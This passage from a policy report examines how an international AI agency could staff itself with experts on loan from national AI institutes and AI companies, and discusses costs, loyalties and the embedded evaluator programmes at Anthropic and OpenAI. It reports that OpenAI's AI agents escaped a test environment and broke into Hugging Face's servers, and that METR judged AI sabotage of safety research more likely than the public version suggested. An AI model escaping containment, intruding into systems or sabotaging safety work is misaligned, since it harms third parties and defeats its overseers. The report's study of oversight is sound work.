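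Asian institutes would second staff from different kinds of employer. Japan's institute belongs to a public agency for information technology. Singapore's is based at a university, and India's works through a network of universities and research bodies, so some of their experts would be university employees. China had no single official institute in early 2025, but Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers had identified five organizations that together did similar work, including a standards committee and a research laboratory. An agency that wanted Chinese experts would have to choose which of these organizations to ask, or let the Chinese government choose.

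Every institute competes with companies for the same people. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and how slow security clearances can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. A posting abroad might help an institute keep someone who wants a change, but it might also introduce that person to better-paid work elsewhere.

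### Loans and joint work so far

Public AI bodies already work together, but mostly without lending each other staff for long periods. When the British and American institutes formed a partnership in April 2024, they planned to explore staff exchanges. They have also tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a joint test, everyone stays with their own employer and each government decides what to share. This arrangement works well between close allies when the companies cooperate, but it gives a third country no independent view of the result.

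The AI Office can take on seconded national experts under the same rules as the rest of the Commission, including the nationality rule. A tester from the British, American, Japanese or Singaporean institute would therefore need an exception. Without exceptions, the scheme excludes most of the institutes that could help the office, including the UK's, which has more than 100 technical staff.

The British government both hosts the *International AI Safety Report* and lends it staff. It commissioned this review of the evidence, and its AI institute provides the secretariat. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and experts from some 30 countries contribute. The arrangement suits a published review because readers can check its claims against the research it cites. An agency that decided whether a company could train a model would need to be more independent of any one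 government, because outsiders could not see most of its evidence.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a panel loses authority unless it balances political legitimacy with scientific independence. The nationality limit helps with legitimacy, and an agency could apply the same limit to staff on loan. The agency would find the limit harder to meet, because it would need dozens of people who can test the newest models, while the panel needs 40 respected scientists.

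### Thirty loans among a hundred posts

Suppose an agency has 100 technical posts. It fills 70 with its own staff and 30 with experts from national institutes, and one country lends 15 of the 30. Suppose each post costs €163,000 a year, the estimated average for a temporary agent at the Commission in 2026, not counting an office and computers.

The host's saving depends on whether the lender pays everything, as it usually does at the IAEA, or the host pays allowances, as the Commission does. The Commission's allowances for an expert from Dublin come to about €70,000 a year.

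| Each year | Lender pays everything | Agency pays allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's cost for 30 lent experts | €0 | €2.1 million |
| Saving compared with hiring them | €4.9 million | €2.8 million |
| Saving as a share of the cost of all 100 posts | 30% | 17% |
| Extra cost of replacing the 15 from one country | €2.4 million | €1.4 million |

People who can test advanced models may cost far more than an average official. At €300,000 a post, the agency would save €9 million if the lender paid everything and €6.9 million if the agency paid the same allowances as before. These are small sums for governments; Britain has just promised its own institute £120 million. Saving money is a weak reason to borrow staff if members are willing to pay dues. A better reason is that the agency may be unable to hire these people at any salary it could offer.

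The country lending the most staff would supply 15% of the technical staff through loans alone. If its citizens also held 10% of the regular posts, it would account for 22 of the 100 technical staff. That is more than twice the American share of the IAEA's regular professionals, but it would not by itself give the country control.

If the country withdrew its loaned staff, the agency would lose 15 people. The seven regular employees could stay, because their contracts are with the agency. But the loaned staff would probably be concentrated in the work that is hardest to recruit for. If 12 of the 15 belonged to a model-testing team of 20, that team would lose 60% of its members.

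Replacing them would also take time. If recruitment took 460 days, as at the UN in the late 1990s, and the lender gave three months' notice, each post would stay empty for about a year, and the agency would lose roughly 15 person-years of work. The agency could shorten the gap by keeping a roster of trained people, as UNMOVIC did, provided they did not all come from the same institute.

The loan would also burden the lender. Fifteen people would be up to 15% of the British institute's technical staff, and a smaller institute could not spare so many. If each country could lend at most six people, the agency would lose no more than six staff when one country withdrew. But it would then need at least five lenders, and it is unclear whether five institutes could each release six experienced testers.

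Dependence on its main funders may be more dangerous to the agency than dependence on loaned staff. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that a major power can leave an agreement when its politics change, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the coalition's executive council, at first only the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. If they paid equal shares and one stopped, the agency could lose the money for 35 of its 70 regular posts, as well as any staff on loan from that country. A limit on loans would not prevent this. The agreement would probably not survive either, since each country would have joined to restrain the other.

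### Experts whose governments are rivals

The main objection to borrowing staff from the institutes is that they exist to serve their governments. The British institute tells applicants that it has "direct lines" to the prime minister's office. In June 2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These links are useful in London, but at an international agency they would make other members wonder whom a British expert reported to, especially after what American intelligence did in Iraq.

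The surveys at the European Commission are little reassurance here, because they covered experts from partner governments. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, have been moving further apart.

An expert could help a rival without stealing a model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains that test results can show a competitor which lines of research are promising. Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can also help others misuse it. Safety research tends to make models more reliable, so it is difficult to share without giving away some commercial or military advantage.

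Thurnherr advised the British and American institutes that, by default, they should not give an international network of similar institutes test results before a model's release or access to the model itself. If the two institutes should be this careful with a network founded without China, the United States is unlikely to let a Chinese official on a two-year loan see the same material.

Companies would also worry that a former employee of an institute might describe their unreleased models to colleagues from other countries. Where the law does not require them to cooperate, they can respond by ending the institute's early access to their models. An institute therefore has a reason to lend staff who know its methods but not the companies' secrets.

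### Mixed teams and work on one's own country

A team of experts from several countries makes it harder for any one of them to slant a finding. The IAEA used such a mixed group for its standard model of a secret nuclear plant. Mixed teams are less useful against leaks, because each additional member might also leak information. If each expert had a 2% chance of leaking, a team of three would have an almost 6% chance of a leak.

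Scher and colleagues accept divided loyalty among inspectors. Under their draft, inspectors who openly represent the United States and China must both be present at the site and approve a large training run in writing, and either can refuse. Neither government has to trust an international official, because its own inspector has seen the code. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow similarly left verification to the parties themselves. However, one side can block a harmless project, and other countries have to rely on two rivals to look after their interests.

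Another precaution would be to bar lent experts from work on their own country. This would stop an American from overlooking a fault in an American model, but it would still let Americans examine Chinese models and Chinese experts examine American ones. Each government would fear this, because experts from a rival may take secrets. One rule cannot prevent both this and experts hiding problems in their own country's models.

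Some tests require a security clearance and access to a model's inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, and who therefore want institutes to recognize one another's results. A ban on staff working on models from their home country would then exclude the only people allowed to run these tests.

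The agency could give the most sensitive cases to experts from third countries. Britain is a possible source. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor 2026) describes the institute as a link to both the United States and China, but Beijing might still see a British tester as an American ally. Experts from Singapore or India could be more acceptable, though the agency would first have to check whether those countries' institutes had enough people with the right experience.

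### Limiting what lent experts see

The agency could also divide its work by sensitivity. The table uses Thurnherr's three categories of information. The last column reserves confidential material for the agency's own employees, as at the IAEA and UNMOVIC.

| Sensitivity | Examples | Who could do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Standards for tests, definitions of incidents, testing software | Lent experts from any member |
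| Depends on the case | Detailed test methods, forecasts, results for released models | Lent experts whom the agency approves for the task |
| High | Unreleased models and their test results, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | The agency's own employees |

Much useful work falls into the first category. An expert from Japan could help write a common test for cyberattack skills without ever seeing an unreleased model, and the standard would remain after the expert returned home. But borrowed testers would then serve mainly as advisers. To test the models that worry governments most, the agency would still have to hire its own staff or employ lent experts directly with the lender's money, as the IAEA does.

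Technical controls can protect files better than they can protect knowledge. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, staff view training data under supervision, the system records what they open, and inspectors cannot remove data or storage devices from the site, but someone could still remember a promising technique. The technical body would also share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, so the two governments with the strongest reasons to compete would know more than anyone else.

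Security clearance is also a problem, because each government sets its own rules. British rules already exclude some of the institute's potential experts. If the agency accepted clearances from only one or two members, those governments could veto its staff. The agency would need its own checks, which members would have to accept before giving its staff access to unreleased models.

### A pooled fund for experts from poorer states

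If each institute pays for the technical staff it lends, they will come mostly from rich countries, as the UN's peacekeeping officers did in the 1990s. One practical reason to avoid this, according to Komaitis, is that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks in local languages or public services that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss.

The agency could employ experts from states that cannot afford to lend staff, paying them from a pooled fund that lenders contribute to. Contributors would not choose the experts, so the experts would have less reason to please them.

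In the example, paying for ten of the 30 lent experts in this way would cost €1.6 million a year. If the lenders of the other 20 had to cover this, each loan would cost them about €82,000 (50%) more. The UN's 13% charge, which some lenders refused to pay, would raise only about €424,000, enough to pay for two or three experts.

The fund could support more experts if they stayed on their home payroll. For someone who earns €30,000 a year at home, it could reimburse the salary and provide €70,000 in allowances. Ten such experts would cost €1 million, or €50,000 for each of the other loans. But they would remain employees of their governments, so under the IAEA's practice they could not work with confidential information.

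Voluntary donations would be easier to agree on but much less reliable, as the UN found with its trust fund for officers from poorer countries. Members could instead fund the posts from their regular dues, at a cost of about 10% of the technical payroll. The experts would then effectively be ordinary fixed-term staff, which might be the better solution if members were willing to pay for it.

Money alone would not provide testers in countries that have none. A country with three specialists would lose a third of them by sending one abroad, and might not get that person back. Scholefield and colleagues mention proposals for regional institutes to serve states that have no national institute. A regional institute could train people from several countries and lend some of them to the agency, while others stayed to test systems their governments were about to buy.

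## Engineers from AI companies for an international AI agency

National AI institutes test the most capable AI models, but only a few companies train them. An engineer who has managed a large training run knows where such runs tend to go wrong, which records show a fault, and which safety tests colleagues no longer trust. An international AI agency could use that knowledge to tell a thorough safety report from a careless one. If a company lent the agency an engineer and kept paying the salary, the agency would not have to match it.

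Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cites an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it.

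METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, also learned more from a company's internal information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and saw material that Anthropic had removed from the public version. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that this led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that AI was more likely to sabotage safety research in two particular ways. An agency would therefore need access to companies' internal information, but it is less clear whether it also needs their employees on its staff, because METR learned this as an outsider.

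### Few proposals for international loans

Explicit proposals to lend company staff to an international AI agency are rare. The closest is *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), which suggests a main committee that would exclude anyone whom a company or government currently employs or pays substantial consulting fees. Former employees could join. Below the committee, four working groups of 15 to 20 experts could each include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society, who would serve two-year terms. The proposal has no rule on who would pay them or what shares they could hold.

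Companies would also have a separate advisory council, which would meet the committee at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Its members could add footnotes to the final report if they all agreed. Morse and colleagues want this contact because people in industry have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". The limit of three company employees per working group would keep them to a fifth of its members at most. This limit suits a panel that reviews evidence better than an inspectorate, where even one company employee who has seen a rival's model could do harm.

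Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports an agency that would inspect data centres and audit AI systems. His essay *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* says the agency would need expertise, a highly international staff and a reputation for neutrality, but does not discuss who would employ the staff. It also suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing. That might reduce the need for company engineers, though the agency would have to be sure that a company's own model would audit the company fairly.

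### American companies and their own government

The closest existing schemes are national. In December 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, launched the US Tech Force. It planned to recruit 1,000 engineers, data scientists and technology leaders for two-year assignments across federal agencies, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *OPM Launches U.S. Tech Force to Advance Federal Technology Leadership*. Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force* lists the first 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. OPM has since added nine more, which can nominate employees for temporary government service.

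Most of the recruits are early in their careers, and the companies mainly supply experienced managers to work with them, as Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) reported. These managers take leave of absence and become full-time government employees, paid by the government. They can keep their shares and return to their old jobs, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025).

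*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports that the Justice Department has also let them keep unvested restricted stock units. These are shares a company promises to hand over in stages, normally only while the employee stays. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected that such people "may still be beholden to an outside employer". OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had said at the launch that the government had looked into the conflicts of interest and did not expect them to keep people away.

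Tech Force is a better model for modernizing government computer systems than for inspecting AI companies. A Microsoft manager who updates a health department's records system might favour Microsoft software, but would not decide whether Microsoft could train its next model.

The US Army chose a looser arrangement in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer and a former chief research officer of OpenAI. They advise the Army part-time, so they can keep their company jobs and don't need a right to return to them. An international agency could get a few weeks of advice a year from similar people, but its members would be very unlikely to accept a serving company executive taking part in a confidential inspection.

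The UK AI Security Institute hires its technical staff, including those from companies, as its own employees.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. An international agency could send its own evaluators into AI companies in the same way, and learn from company engineers without borrowing them.

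| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people from METR | Teams from Apollo Research (six people), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team | What each assessment needs, within an agreed scope |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
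| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove certain kinds of information | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture from METR. It also decides which passages in a report contain information it can remove, but METR can state publicly how much access it received.

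METR has estimated how fast Anthropic is improving its models. For eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees there, who interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of how fast the models are improving.

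OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can refuse requests for more access. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

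Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She considered those conversations essential because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise.

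The critic SE Gyges makes a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An agency created by treaty could solve the problem of authority, because a company could not end its access. It could also pay its own evaluators from members' dues, which would fit Anthropic's view of how evaluations should be funded. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

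The staffing looks manageable, since an agency with 100 technical posts could place six people in each of ten companies and have 40 left for other work. These teams could examine training runs, test the company's monitoring and question its engineers in person. In an earlier review by SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions in two months.

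The agency would still need enough expertise of its own to know what to ask and to recognize an evasive answer. It would also need methods that work at every company, whereas an embedded team learns mostly about one. Former employees of AI companies could help with both, as could current employees on loan, though current employees would have greater conflicts of interest.

### Shares that a finding could move

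Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An engineer on loan would not meet this standard if the agency examined a company in which the engineer still held shares. The European Commission stopped accepting most company employees in 2008, and WHO has banned them since 2016, but neither rule was designed for people whose wealth might depend on the result of a single inspection.

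Suppose an engineer holds shares worth €1 million in their company, and the agency delays the company's next model. If the shares fell by 10%, the engineer would lose €100,000, or 61% of the €163,000 a year that an average technical post might cost the agency. These figures are invented, but other members would find even a much smaller loss hard to ignore.

Barring engineers from work involving their own employer would not remove the conflict of interest. A delay at a rival could raise the value of the employer's shares, so engineers would have a financial interest in finding fault with rival companies. The bar would have to extend to every close competitor, which in practice would exclude the engineers from examining most of the models the agency is there to examine.

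A blind trust, in which a trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what the trust holds, is a partial remedy. The trust becomes blind only once the trustee has sold the original shares and bought something else. The trustee cannot sell stock that has not vested, and may have difficulty selling shares in a company that is not listed on a stock exchange.

The company could instead pay out the unvested stock at a fixed price before the loan begins. The engineer would then have nothing to gain or lose from the agency's findings, at least until returning to the company. But they would give up any later rise in value, which few may be willing to do at a fast-growing company. Tech Force avoided this problem by letting people keep their stock. An agency that insisted on full divestment would mostly attract people who were already rich, had little stock or cared a great deal about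 the work.

### Rivals' secrets and a small group of firms

Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, a non-profit that doesn't sell models. Anthropic explains that evaluators also work with other companies and could reveal something by accident, and that the architecture usually matters little for assessing risk. The six METR staff involved work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps them apart from its other staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. A company this cautious with a non-profit is unlikely to accept a competitor's engineer, who might take a useful idea back to their employer without copying any files.

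The agency could allow loaned engineers to see only their own employer's models, where they would have little to steal. But they would then be assessing their colleagues' work, and perhaps their own. A waiting period after the loan would protect rivals better, but it would have to last until the secrets were out of date. The company would lose the engineer for longer, and the engineer's skills would fade. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts in its rules for assessors, so at least one company already treats later employment as a risk.

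With so few leading developers, the agency would also depend heavily on each one. In the 100-post example, 30 experts are on loan and no country can supply more than six of them. The agency would have to count company engineers towards the limit for their company's home country. Ten engineers from American companies would then exceed the limit before the US government had lent anyone. Three American firms could lend two people each, but only if the American institute lent nobody.

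Companies might also choose whom to lend based on their own interests. Tech Force partners can nominate employees, and a company nominating staff to an agency might prefer someone who shares its view of regulation. The agency could instead advertise the posts openly and choose among applicants. That would give it more candidates, but some might be people their company did not want to release, perhaps because they knew the most.

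### How freely a lent engineer could speak

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

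The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the three had been fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as before.

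The public accounts do not show who is right. OpenAI had good reason to act if the researchers disclosed something that could have helped an attacker or a competitor, but otherwise it dismissed people for doing their jobs. The claim that colleagues are afraid comes from the researchers themselves, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff.

An engineer on loan to an international agency would talk to outsiders every day about subjects on which their employer has secrets, and the company and the agency might disagree about what the engineer could disclose. If the company had the final say, the engineer could lose their career over a remark that the agency considered routine. An engineer who was dismissed would normally also lose any unvested stock. A cautious engineer would therefore say less than the agency needed, even if the company never asked them to keep quiet.

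Under OpenAI's embedded assessments, the company also restricts how assessors use what employees tell them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, stresses Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. But Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal, so readers know that information is missing.

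A loan agreement could protect the engineer better. The company could release the engineer in advance from confidentiality on agreed subjects, such as safety tests and incidents, and let an independent arbiter decide disputed cases. The agency could promise a job or a year's salary to anyone the company refused to take back. Companies would probably respond by lending people who know fewer secrets and would therefore be less useful to the agency.

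### Knowledge that ages quickly

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast in the past year as they had before, though the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If the pace held at twice the earlier rate, an engineer on a two-year loan would miss as much progress as used to take four years. Much of the engineer's general knowledge, such as how to organize a training run, would remain useful, but techniques for testing the newest model might be out of date within months.

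Six-month loans would keep knowledge more current. But the agency would spend part of each loan on security checks and training, and having people move more often between the agency and the companies would create more chances for leaks. The IAEA has already spent much longer than six months recruiting its AI engineer. An agency that used short loans would have to approve candidates in advance, perhaps through a roster like UNMOVIC's.

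### Which work would be left

If the engineers took unpaid leave, as the Tech Force managers do, their company would no longer control their salaries. The agency could employ them itself, as the IAEA employs its cost-free experts, and give them the same duties as other staff. They could then meet a formal rule that only employees see confidential material, but they could still be hoping to return to a company that the agency inspects. The agency would also have to pay the salaries that the company would otherwise cover. Ten engineers at €300,000 each would cost it €3 million a year, and those used to much higher pay might still refuse.

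Advisers with no power to make decisions are cheaper and easier to find. Company engineers could explain how a new training method works, comment on a draft test and warn that a requirement is impractical. If the agency published their advice with the names of their employers, competitors and outside researchers could correct it. But advisers who cannot see the evidence in a case can give only general answers. Those who help to draft a standard can also still influence it, as critics of WHO's rules pointed out. The agency could reduce this influence by separately asking engineers from several companies the same question.

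Company engineers would probably be most useful as teachers. They could show the agency's staff how to read training records and set up a secure place to test a model, using openly released models for practice. This would take weeks and require no access to a rival's systems. Each engineer's lessons would reflect one company's methods, so the agency would need teachers from several companies. It would also have to repeat the courses often, because methods change and trained staff leave.
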